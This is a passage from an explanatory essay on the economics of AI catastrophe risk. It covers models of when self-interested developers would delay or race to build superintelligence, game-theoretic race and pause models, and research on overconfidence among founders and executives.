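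Bostrom's own timing model works in the same way. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the risk falls by more than the person's chance of dying that year multiplied by the chance that a launch would succeed. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes a tenth of what remains each year. The first year of waiting cuts the risk by 5 percentage points. Against that, 2.5% of people die during the year, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so the loss is only about 1.25 points. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of 9.4 years in this case, and about eight months if the risk starts at 20%. Discounting at 3% lengthens the two delays to 11.3 and 2.6 years, because it lowers the present value of the long life that a successful launch would bring.

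These delays are short compared with the bans some people propose, but a nine-year wait would be an enormous concession from a company trying to stay ahead by months. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he suggests moving quickly until the technology exists and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it widely. He also warns that a badly run pause could push the work into secret or military projects, and says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

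Jones leaves delay out of his model, though he notes that waiting may be best while the risk can still be lowered. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added the option of pausing to Jones's model. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code, which had selected choices that were better than similar ones but not necessarily the best overall. The corrected code shows that pausing is best for some parameter values where he had missed this.

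All of this makes it harder to defend a selfish developer who races. Someone who would rather take a 30% risk of catastrophe than die at 80 can still be foolish to take it this year, if waiting a few years would remove most of it. But a selfish person will wait less time than humanity should, because humanity can wait a century for a safer system as new people are born, and the person deciding will be dead by then. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should take even riskier gambles.

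### When doom makes people impatient

Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), cite work on a "paradox of doom", which holds that acknowledging the risk of extinction reduces the incentive to prevent it. A developer who thinks catastrophe is likely may therefore be less willing to make sacrifices to prevent it. One way this can happen is that people who may not be alive in twenty years have less reason to give something up now for a benefit that arrives then, so a danger they cannot remove has the same effect as a higher discount rate.

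The person with 40 years left shows how this could work for AI. Waiting five years gave them a 79% chance of the long life, against 70% for launching now. Suppose they also believe there is a 5% chance each year that something else, such as a rival's AI or a war, destroys humanity first, and that a successful launch would end that danger. Their chance of getting the long life by waiting drops to about 62%, so they should launch now. Their pessimism about other dangers has made them less careful, even though they think their own system is as dangerous as before.

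This only applies to risk that comes from elsewhere. If the person learned that their own system carried a 60% risk instead of 30%, and that waiting would still bring it down to 10%, they would have a stronger reason to wait. So when a developer says doom is likely, it matters a lot whether they mean the risk from their own work or the risk from elsewhere.

### How certain is the long life?

In every calculation so far, the AI either kills everyone or delivers the promised years, but it might do neither. Superintelligence could be safe and still fail to stop aging, or the treatments could arrive after the person has died.

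Suppose that a safe launch gives the person the 400 years only one time in ten, and that otherwise they get their usual 40. If all years count equally, the break-even risk falls from 90% to 47%. If the person discounts future years at 3% a year, it falls from 30% to 4%, which is roughly what Jones would allow for wealth alone. The one-in-ten chance is a guess, as a 10% estimate of the harm would be. Häggström (2025) points out in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that nobody has a reliable probability that a new model will cause a catastrophe. Nobody has a reliable probability that one will cure aging either, and a developer who doubts estimates of the harm but is confident about the cure can justify almost any risk.

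Bostrom accepts that more limited AI, or ordinary medical research, could produce effective treatments for aging before superintelligence arrives. People would then have much longer to live even without it, and he finds that some of them should be willing to wait decades for AI to become safe.

Risks also accumulate across releases. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, a threshold he calls his "Faust parameter", partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure separately to each new model. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. After eighteen, the combined risk would be just over 30%, so a person with a break-even risk of 30% should refuse the whole series at the outset if the long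 life is that many releases away.

### Gambling with other people's lives

Patients who choose surgery risk only their own lives. In Häggström's example, a taxi driver offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Most passengers would refuse, but at least the driver asks them. Häggström writes that Sam Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives a new AI model might put at risk.

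The table of ages shows that this conflict would exist even if everybody wanted the long life. At a 3% discount rate, a launch that carries a 40% risk is a good bet for an executive with 15 years left, but a bad one for people with 40 years left and a very bad one for people with 60. The executive would be rational to take it, but would be acting against the interests of most of the people who would share the result. Bostrom recognizes that the old and the sick have reason to want an earlier launch than the young and healthy. He suggests that love for their grandchildren would lead some of the old to favor more caution, but that love for their parents would lead some of the young to favor an earlier launch.

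In 2025 Häggström called for elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. In his reply to Bostrom he required at least the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He doesn't require everyone to agree, because giving each person a veto would effectively ban any large project. No existing institution could collect even majority consent, so in practice his standard would stop the companies for a long time. Still, he raises the issue of consent, which Bostrom doesn't discuss.

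Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in the online discussion of Bostrom's paper that ordinary people want more than long and pleasant lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse the narrow view as a whole, but thinks it may be part of a more complex ethics and is worth studying separately. Another commenter compared the model to working out what someone should do if they don't want to die and don't care whether they kill other people. That is a serious criticism of the model as a guide for governments. But the argument that self-interest will restrain AI developers depends on such a person holding back, and in Bostrom's model that person often goes ahead despite the risk.

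### What self-interest forbids

A rational person who cared only about themselves would refuse to take more than a few percent risk of catastrophe for money, and a billionaire would refuse even much smaller risks. They would turn down a near-certain catastrophe unless they valued the distant future almost as much as the present. They would also wait whenever safety research was reducing the risk faster than aging was reducing their chance to benefit.

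A rational, self-interested person can accept a 10 or 20% chance of killing everyone in return for a good chance of living for centuries, and can accept a higher risk as they get older. If Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25% is read as a risk of extinction, it lies between the 4.9% that Jones finds acceptable for faster growth alone and the 29% he finds acceptable if AI also doubles life expectancy. Amodei has written that AI could compress a century of scientific progress into a decade, so he may well expect gains of that kind. This does not mean he reasons selfishly or has done any such calculation.

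If a developer did reason this way, telling them that they would die too would not change their mind. But good evidence that AI won't cure aging soon, or that a five-year delay would remove most of the danger, could give them a selfish reason to stop.

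## Does a race cancel the deterrent effect of a shared catastrophe?

A selfish developer can often gain by waiting for safety research, but only if nobody else launches first. Game theorists disagree about whether the prospect of dying together still deters rational developers when they have rivals.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) published the first formal model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

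Suppose that there are n teams, that none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same s. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε (epsilon) raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it does win, its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. The gain and the cost balance when

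s × e / μ = 1 / n, or s = μ / (e × n).

If this comes to 1 or more, every team takes full precautions.

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. But if e is 0.5, two teams choose full safety and the risk disappears. Armstrong and colleagues interpret this as the effect of less hostile competition, but e also measures how bad it is to lose compared with dying. When e = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, so a team that expects to lose has nothing more to fear. When e = 0.5, a disaster is twice as bad for a team as losing. So even in this first model, fear of a shared catastrophe can stop racing teams from cutting precautions if they would much rather lose than die.

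### When the loss cancels out

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a preprint revised in May 2026, comes to a much darker conclusion. Tan describes a preemption game, in which two players can each deploy AGI at any moment and the first to do so takes most or all of the prize. Let V be the value of a safe AGI, π (pi) the probability that it is safe, D the cost of a catastrophe to each player, I the cost of the leader's investment, and S the share of the prize that goes to the follower, who did not deploy. Leading is worth

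(1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I,

and following is worth

S × π × V − (1 − π) × D.

The term (1 − π) × D appears in both the leader's and the follower's payoffs, because the follower dies in the leader's catastrophe too. The two terms therefore cancel when a player compares leading with following. If the follower gets nothing, which Tan thinks is nearly true of AGI, leading is better whenever V is greater than I/π, however large the catastrophe would be.

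It does affect whether deployment is worth anything. With S = 0, leading is worth more than 0 only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π) × D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", where a player deploys even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had deployed.

Suppose that AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, the investment costs 1 and each player loses 20 in a catastrophe. The suicide region then runs from V = 1.25 to V = 6.25. If V is 4, leading is worth 3.2 − 4 − 1 = −1.8 and following is worth −4, so each player prefers to lead. If each player loses 40 in a catastrophe instead, the suicide region extends up to V = 11.25. Leading is then worth −5.8 and following −8, so leading is still better by 2.2. The worse catastrophe makes the race more harmful but doesn't make either player less willing to race, because it lowers both payoffs by the same amount.

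Tan concludes that higher catastrophic risk does not deter the race. In the model, that is true of the size of the catastrophe but less true of its probability, because an AGI that is less likely to be safe is also less likely to deliver the prize. With V = 4, a player would rather follow than lead once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 75%. This deterrent is weak, but it affects Tan's prediction that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race. Tan reasons that a disaster would only raise the players' estimate of D. It might also lower their estimate of π, which would raise the threshold for deploying.

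Shah used a comparison with nuclear weapons to argue that AI developers should be less reckless than nuclear powers, since a destructive AI also destroys whoever deployed it. Tan uses the same comparison to argue the reverse. In a nuclear stand-off, a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so the harm it would suffer in a war counts fully against striking. In the AGI race, a country that holds back may still be destroyed in a catastrophe its rival causes. Both are right about who would die, but they disagree about how much safer a player becomes by holding back.

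Tan assumes that a player who holds back becomes no safer, because the rival will deploy instead, at the same risk. Tan's comparison between leading and following leaves out the case in which neither player deploys, which is worth 0 to each. In the example, a player who expected the other to wait would compare −1.8 for deploying with 0 for waiting, and would wait too. Tan cites the United States and China as support for the theory, since both sped up AI development in 2024 and 2025 as experts were warning of the danger. But two countries that didn't believe the experts would have sped up as well.

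### Four worlds

In Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the players can escape the race. This too is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. They model two countries that each choose either to race or to pause. Five quantities determine what the countries do:

- The capability gap, Δ (delta), is the lead that one country has over the other. It is 0 when they are level.
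- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W.
- The cost of catastrophe, C, falls on both countries. It is measured on the same scale, so C = 5 means that catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good.
- Uncertainty, σ (sigma), determines how much luck affects who wins. When it is small, a slight lead nearly always decides the race.
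- Safety, s, is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. If a racing country wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe.

Depending on these values, the countries end up in one of four "worlds". Both race in Preemption, and both pause in Safe Harmony. In Trust, each wants to do whatever the other does. Economists call this a coordination game, and it depends on trust because both countries prefer joint restraint, but neither will pause unless it expects the other to. In Subversion, the leading country pauses and the other races to overtake it.

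### Two equal rivals

The case of two level countries, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, shows how large C has to be. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. A country that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds by exp((1 − s)/σ) = exp(1.5), or about 4.48. Its chance of winning rises to 4.48/5.48, or 81.76%, and the pausing country's chance falls to 18.24%.

When both pause, each country's expected utility is 0.5, because it has an even chance of a safe win worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 0. A country that races alone gets

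0.8176 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C) = 0.6949 − 0.1226 × C.

The remaining cases work in the same way:

| | The other pauses | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.5 | 0.1824 − 0.1226 × C |
| Race | 0.6949 − 0.1226 × C | 0.425 − 0.15 × C |

If the other country pauses, pausing is better when 0.5 > 0.6949 − 0.1226C, so C must be above about 1.6. If the other country races, pausing is better when 0.1824 − 0.1226C > 0.425 − 0.15C. This simplifies to 0.0274C > 0.2426, so C must be above about 8.9.

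When C is below 1.6, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both paused. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they face a trust game, in which each does best by matching the other's choice. If C is 5, for example, each gets 0.5 when both pause and −0.33 when both race, but a country that pauses alone gets −0.43. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races.

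These thresholds correspond to break-even risks. With W = 1, a safe loss is worth 0 and a safe win is worth 1, so the break-even risk is 1/(1 + C). A country that would accept more than a 39% risk of catastrophe to turn certain defeat into victory will race regardless of what the other does. One that would accept between 10% and 39% will pause if it trusts the other to pause, and one below 10% will pause even without that trust. A selfish person with the 29% break-even risk that Jones calculates for faster growth and a doubled lifespan would fall in the middle group. The match is rough because Jones compares success with life as it is now, while here the alternative to winning is defeat.

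### How firm are the thresholds?

The thresholds depend a good deal on the assumptions. Restraint becomes easier if σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, because racing then gives less of an advantage, and the game is a trust game when C is between about 0.8 and 2.2. Restraint also becomes easier if the loser still gets some of the benefits. With W at 0.7 for that reason, the game is a trust game when C is between 0.8 and 5.9.

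In this model, a more dangerous race gives countries more reason to agree on a pause, but each also has more to lose by pausing alone. If racing carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, with W and σ as before, the lower threshold falls to about 0.6 but the upper one rises to about 21. A country in the model gains speed by giving up safety, so a rival that takes more risk is also harder to beat.

A lead also affects who pauses. If Δ is 0.2, the leading country has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice. The other country can raise its chance from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the other country races, which is the situation in Subversion. When C is above 3.6, both pause.

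*Racing to the Precipice* could already express the preferences of a country for which C exceeds the value of winning, although Roussel and colleagues present this as a departure from it. The two models use different scales, and e in the earlier one corresponds to W/(1 + C). The new feature is that each country must either race or pause, whereas teams in the 2013 model could adjust their safety by degrees.

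In this model, a pause makes AI perfectly safe and one of the two countries still wins the full prize afterwards, an assumption that makes a moratorium more attractive. If a joint pause left some risk or reduced the benefits, it would be worth less than 0.5, and the countries would agree to it only at a higher C.

They also argue that the world is moving toward a stable moratorium because people increasingly see loss of control as costly. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes, mostly from 2023 and 2024. But the 43% of people who told a pollster that they were at least somewhat concerned about extinction by AI may have meant that it is likely, not that it would be worse than they used to think. In the model, a higher probability and a higher cost have different effects. None of this evidence measures how governments weigh catastrophe against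 losing to a rival.

### Why the models disagree

The condition for going ahead against a rival who will not stop was p − q < (1 − p) × G / L, where p is the risk if both continue and q is the risk if only the rival does. Tan's result is the special case where p equals q. The left side is then 0, so no loss, however large, can make stopping worthwhile. If p is even slightly higher than q, a large enough loss can outweigh the advantage of racing. For the two equal countries, p is 15% and q is about 12.3%, because a country that pauses alone still has an 18% chance of winning, and its AI would be safe.

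In practice, a very small reduction in risk affects the decision about as much as none. If a lone pause removed only a tenth of a percentage point of risk instead of 2.7 points, a country would pause alone only if C were above about 240. A company that is one of several with similar systems may be in roughly this position, but one that sets the pace for the others, or whose methods they copy, may reduce the risk much more by stopping. Nobody has measured how much any actual company would reduce the risk by stopping, so we can't tell from the models which case is more realistic.

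Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, describes a case in between. Each player chooses how many restrictions to place on its technology, and the least careful player alone determines the risk to everyone. As in Tan's model, a player that is more careful than its rivals lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer. Complete recklessness by everyone is therefore always an equilibrium, meaning that no player would gain by changing its choice alone. But if all players are equally careful, the first to loosen its restrictions increases the risk, and its fear of death gives it a reason not to. A more cautious equilibrium can therefore also exist.

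That equilibrium may still be dangerous. In Polborn's numerical example, two players value winning at only a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe, so their break-even risk is about 9%. The safest equilibrium carries a 7% risk if extra strength gives a modest advantage, but a 42% risk if that advantage is nearly decisive. Both players would prefer to be more careful together, but each could then gain by being slightly less careful than the other.

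Polborn also finds that two competitors are usually more dangerous than five, because a small increase in strength is less likely to decide who wins when there are more competitors. The 2013 model implies the opposite when teams know nothing about their capabilities. In that model, a team endangers the world only if it wins, and each team is less likely to win when there are five, so it has less reason to be careful. It is therefore unclear whether merging AI companies would make a race between them safer.

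### Prisoner's dilemma or trust game?

If the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, a pause needs enforcement, because each would break an agreement even if it were certain that the other would keep it. If they are in a trust game, a pause mainly needs reassurance, because each would keep the agreement if it were certain that the other would too.

Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, start from the prisoner's dilemma and, according to Tan, find that it becomes a coordination game when the risk from misaligned AGI outweighs the advantage of being first. The calculation for two equal countries has the same structure, with the change at a C of 1.6. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman call the race a trust dilemma from the outset. As Roussel and colleagues summarize their argument, racing increases the danger of both a war between great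 powers and a loss of control, so mutual restraint is the only sound strategy for rational states.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that the case for racing depends on its being a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that supporters of racing may overestimate what the winner would gain, and that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race. If they are right, W is smaller than those supporters think and a rival's choice is not fixed in advance, both of which favor the trust game. Dung is also one of Roussel's co-authors, so the two papers are not independent.

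Some developers' stated preferences fit a trust game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange from the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where someone asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Neither risked anything by answering this way, since neither expected the condition to hold. But if they meant what they said, they do not want to race against rivals who have stopped, and an appeal to self-interest can influence them to some degree.

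### A race already under way

Tan accepts that fear of catastrophe could produce restraint before a race begins, when the players can still choose whether to cooperate. Tan argues that the RAND model applies to that stage, but that once the race has started, the rival accelerates by default and waiting leads to either defeat or catastrophe.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that restraint can survive in a race that has already started. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop their technology, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), while safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research, a disaster may strike and end both firms' profits forever. A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own technology improves and shrink at a lower rate β as its rival's improves.

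In the simplest case, the disaster has a constant chance per unit of time, λ (lambda), whenever technology is ahead of safety. If both firms race instead of keeping level with safety research, their profits grow faster by (1 − g) × (α − β). When λ is below this amount, the extra growth is worth the danger, and lasting joint restraint is impossible. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up more growth, (1 − g) × α, because the rival keeps taking business from it. When λ is above this larger amount, a firm does better by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does. When λ is between the two amounts, two firms that start level with safety research may either race forever or hold back together, depending on what each expects of the other.

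With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, for instance, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. The limits mark out the same three zones as for Roussel's two countries, but here the firms can watch each other and respond. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits as the cost of a disaster, and they note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about harm to society.

Their model doesn't refute Tan's, because the prize is different. Their firms earn profits continuously, so a firm that falls behind can catch up, and if one firm stops cooperating, its rival has time to respond. In Tan's game, one deployment ends the competition, and any response comes too late. Tan's conclusion is therefore more plausible for the last step before a decisive AI system, if there is such a step, than for the years of development before it.

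Restraint also depends on how soon firms can see each other's progress. If a firm can hide its newest technology for a time, it can build a lead before its rival reacts. At middling levels of risk, Fudenberg and Koh find that joint restraint may last only if this delay is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues had found that information makes a race more dangerous. In their model, two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 run a 67% risk of disaster if they know each other's capabilities, compared with 50% if they know nothing, because teams that learn they are close together cut their precautions to get ahead. But those teams choose their safety level only once, so they can't use what they learn to check whether a rival is keeping a promise.

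### What each side believes about the other

All these models assume the players are rational, and most assume the players agree about the danger. Roussel and colleagues treat C as an objective quantity and leave mistaken or differing beliefs about it to later work. Tan does consider players who each think their own AI is safer than the other's, and finds that this belief gives them a further reason to go first.

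Differing beliefs about C could make Roussel's model much less hopeful. Suppose that C is really 5 for both of the equal countries, but one of them thinks it is 1. That country races whatever the other does. The other country knows that C is 5, but it would pause against a racing rival only if C were at least 8.9, so it races too. One country's mistake therefore leaves both worse off than if they had both paused.

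A race can cancel the deterrent effect of a shared catastrophe if a firm merely suspects that its rival might make a mistake. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, studies firms that can stop only permanently. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each is certain that the other is rational, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and then prefer to stop too. But if news of a stop travels slowly, it can be rational for both to continue until disaster strikes.

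They then suppose that each firm suspects its rival might be a "crazy type" that never stops. When the danger is high enough that each firm would stop at once if the other did, and trust is high, two rational firms very probably stop. When trust is intermediate, they may stop immediately or race until disaster comes. Faster detection doesn't always help at this level of trust, because it tempts each firm to wait until it sees the other stop. When trust is low, both firms race until disaster comes, even if both are rational and would have stopped had each been sure of the other.

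## How overconfident are people who run risky ventures?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two rational firms may race until disaster strikes because each suspects that the other is irrational. That suspicion is more reasonable the more often people who run risky ventures misjudge their chances. Psychologists and economists have studied such misjudgments since the 1970s, mostly in students, founders of small firms and executives of large ones.

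### Three kinds of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three mistakes that people call overconfidence. Overestimation is overrating one's own ability, control or chance of success, as when a student who got three answers right believes she got five. Overplacement is rating oneself too highly relative to others. Overprecision is being surer of one's estimates than their accuracy warrants. Researchers usually test for overprecision by asking people for a range they are 90% sure contains a quantity such as the length of the Nile. These ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

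Two older findings fit this scheme. In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer described an "illusion of control", a form of overestimation. She sold $1 lottery tickets to office workers and let only some of them choose their own ticket. When she later offered to buy the tickets back, those who had chosen asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96. In 1980 Neil Weinstein asked college students to compare their prospects with their classmates'. On average they thought good things were more likely to happen to them and bad things less likely, which he called unrealistic optimism. Because it involves comparison with others, this is closer to overplacement.

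People who believe they are invincible overestimate their chance of escaping harm, and if they are certain of it, they are overprecise too. Weinstein's kind of optimism, in which people think they are less at risk than others, makes little sense for a catastrophe that kills everyone. But a developer can still believe that a system under their control won't cause one, as Langer's office workers seemed to believe that choosing a lottery ticket improved its chance of winning. Developers can also believe that their own system is safer than a rival's, which is overplacement if it isn't true.

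Overestimation can bring the risk a developer perceives below their break-even risk. Overprecision makes them less willing to wait for evidence. Suppose two developers both have a break-even risk of 10% and both estimate the risk at 5%. The first is sure of the 5%. The second thinks there is a 4 in 5 chance that the risk is 1% and a 1 in 5 chance that it is 21%, which also averages 5%. If they had to decide today, both would go ahead. But the second has a reason to wait for a test that would reveal the true risk, because she would stop if it were 21%, while the first sees no use for the test.

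### Easy tasks and hard ones

People are often underconfident too. Moore and Healy point out that people tend to think they are worse than others on the same tasks where they most overestimate their own performance. In one experiment they cite, the average student estimated only a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon.

They explain this by people's limited information, without assuming any error of reasoning. Suppose students expect to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but it is so hard that everyone scores 2. A student has a rough sense of how badly it went. If she weighs that sense and her earlier expectation equally, she guesses that she scored 3.5. She knows even less about how the others did, so she stays closer to 5 and guesses that they scored 4.25. She overestimates her own score but wrongly thinks she did worse than the others. On an easy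 quiz where everyone scores 8, the same reasoning leads her to guess 6.5 for herself and 5.75 for the others, so she underestimates her own score but wrongly thinks she did better than they did.

This theory also predicts that people will overestimate small dangers. In studies that Moore and Healy review, people did overestimate their risk of getting cancer, being injured in a terrorist attack and dying in the coming year. People also tend to think that rare events, good or bad, are less likely to happen to them than to others. Some of what Weinstein found may therefore reflect how rare the misfortunes on his list were, rather than a feeling of being specially protected.

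Keeping control of a superintelligent system would presumably be hard. If the theory applies, we would expect developers to overestimate their own chance of success but think their rivals more likely to succeed. Coxon and Marks describe almost the reverse at Anthropic, where people expect rivals to be less responsible. Either developers think safety is easier than it is, or their low opinion of their rivals has some other cause, such as loyalty or good evidence.

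### Founders and their odds

The best-known study of founders, *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988), used a spring 1985 survey of 2,994 Americans who had recently started or acquired a small business. Asked for the odds that their business would succeed, 81% said at least 7 in 10 and 33% said 10 in 10. The average was 8.1 in 10, compared with only 5.9 for "any business like yours". 68% rated their own odds as better than those of similar businesses, and 5% rated them as worse. Founders with little education, experience or capital were about as optimistic as well-prepared ones.

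Earlier research suggested that between 50 and 71% of businesses closed or changed hands within five years. The founders had strong reasons to think carefully about this risk, since half had invested at least $20,000 and the typical founder worked 60 hours a week or more. These stakes evidently did not make them cautious when they stated their odds.

The comparison with past failure rates is rough. The survey didn't define success, and the failure rates include businesses whose owners sold at a profit. Most of the founders' businesses had already survived for several months, so the sample missed the quickest failures. Cooper and colleagues also suspect that people talk up a choice once they have made it. If so, some of the founders' optimism came after they decided to start a business and can't have caused that decision.

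### Most people can rationally think they are above average

The economists Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra raised a more basic objection in *Apparent Overconfidence* (2011). Even if everyone reasons perfectly, most people may think they are probably better than average.

Suppose, for example, that half of all new drivers are skilled and never crash, while the other half are unskilled and have a 40% chance of crashing in their first year. After a year, 80% of drivers have had no crash. The chance that one of them is skilled is 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. So 80% of drivers rationally think they are more likely than not to be in the better half, and the 20% who crashed know they are in the worse half.

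If everyone reasons well, the average of their estimates should still match the share who turn out to be right. In this example, drivers' average estimate of their chance of being skilled is 0.8 × 62.5%, or 50%, and 50% of drivers are skilled. The 68% of founders who thought they had better odds than similar businesses may have been rational. But the founders' average estimate of 8.1 in 10 was justified only if about 81% of them succeeded, which is unlikely unless they defined success much more loosely than survival.

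AI developers have less excuse than drivers for thinking they are more careful than their peers. None of them has caused a catastrophe, and everyone knows it, so a clean record gives no company a reason to rank itself above the others. A company could conclude from its own record that it was probably one of the more careful ones only if it ignored its rivals' records.

### Executives who bet their own money

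People risk no money when they answer a survey, so economists have looked for signs of overconfidence in how executives handle their own wealth. In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, Malmendier and Tate (2004) studied chief executives of 477 large American companies between 1980 and 1994. Companies paid them partly in stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. A chief executive's salary, reputation and shares already depend on one company, so a cautious person would usually cash in valuable options as soon as the rules allowed and invest the money elsewhere. Most options lasted ten years and could typically be used in full after five. Malmendier and Tate classified chief executives as overconfident if they ever kept an option until its last year. These "Longholders" were 85 of the 661 chief executives, or 13%.

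Inside information doesn't explain the delay well. Executives who knew something the market didn't should have made money by waiting, but those who kept options past the point at which a cautious person would have sold did better than the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, only about 46% of the time. Laziness doesn't explain the delay well either, since more than 68% of the Longholders had made other trades in their own portfolios in the two years before the option expired.

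The possibility that Longholders simply like risk is harder to rule out. The same problem arises with AI developers, who may go ahead because they misjudge the danger or because they accept it. Malmendier and Tate answer that some executives regularly bought more of their own company's stock, which a preference for risk would explain only if they sought risk rather than merely tolerated it. They also found that overconfident executives' investment depended more on how much cash their company had, as one would expect of people who think investors undervalue their shares. Someone who merely tolerated risk should have been more willing to borrow. *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, a later study based on detailed assessments of executives' personalities, partly supports their reading. It found that Longholders had lower general ability and other traits usually associated with overconfident people.

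Malmendier and Tate's later review, *Behavioral CEOs* (2015), classifies around 20% of chief executives as overconfident in the 1980s and early 1990s, but around 40% in more recent data. The rise may not reflect a change in character, because companies granted far more options in the later years, which gave executives more chances to hold one too long and be classified as overconfident. Results from two databases that should have identified the same people were only moderately correlated (0.56).

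The most important result for the appeal to self-interest is that these executives stayed overconfident even with their own fortunes at stake. Malmendier and Tate warn that tying managers' pay more closely to shareholders' interests may not help, because an overconfident manager already believes he is serving those interests. A developer who is sure their system is safe would likewise think they were protecting their own life.

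Still, the executives' mistake cost them little. On average, the options they kept did about as well as the index, so they mainly gave up protection against a bad year. People may think harder when a mistake would kill them. Malmendier and Tate's theory also includes a check on overspending, the reluctance to sell new shares, that would not work for extinction risk. An overconfident executive wrongly thinks that investors undervalue his company's shares, so he overspends mainly when the company has plenty of its own cash. But investors have little reason to mark down an AI company's shares for a danger that would kill them whether or not they invested, so underrating that danger would not make a developer think the shares were undervalued and hesitate to sell them.

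### Ranges that are too narrow

*Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) tested overprecision in people who forecast for a living. In 40 quarterly surveys from 2001 to 2011, finance executives, mostly chief financial officers of American companies, predicted the return of the S&P 500 over the next year. Each also gave a low figure that they thought the return had a 1 in 10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding. The return should therefore have landed between the two figures 80% of the time. Over 13,346 forecasts, it did so 36.3% of the time.

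The 13,346 forecasts were all for the same index, so they are not independent tests, and a few bad years could make all the executives look overconfident at once. But even in the calmest quarters, the actual return fell within their ranges only 59% of the time. The ranges were also narrow compared with past returns, a comparison that doesn't depend on how the index later performed. They spanned 14.5 percentage points on average, while the middle 80% of past yearly returns spanned 42.2. Usually only 5 to 8% of the people invited replied, and they may not have been typical, but a separate study of Japanese chief executives, using fifty years of surveys, found similar errors.

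Ben-David and colleagues found that executives who forecast narrow ranges for stock market returns were also too sure about their own companies' projects. Their companies seemed to invest and borrow more, though the data can't show that this overconfidence was the cause.

In *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020) followed individual finance chiefs through 14,800 forecasts. The executives' central predictions were right on average, so they were not especially optimistic, but the ranges they gave around those predictions were too narrow. After the market landed outside someone's range, that person's next range was considerably wider, so the executives did learn something from their mistakes. An AI developer can learn this way from a failed product launch or a small accident, but not from extinction.

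*Overconfidence over the lifespan* (2017) found that older people are more certain that they know the truth, but that age has little relation to how much people overestimate their performance or their standing relative to others. Young people may therefore take more risks because they tolerate risk better, rather than because they are more overconfident.

### What power does

Leading might itself make people overconfident. Nathanael Fast and his colleagues at Stanford, London Business School and Northwestern ran four experiments on power and the illusion of control. In one, participants predicted the roll of a die and could either roll it themselves or let someone else do it. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2008), everyone in the group made to feel powerful chose to roll it themselves, compared with 58% of the group made to feel powerless. The Association for Psychological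 Science's *Power and the Illusion of Control* introduces this work by saying that even ordinary people seem to take on "an air of invincibility" after a promotion, but the die experiment measured only a preference for rolling the die oneself.

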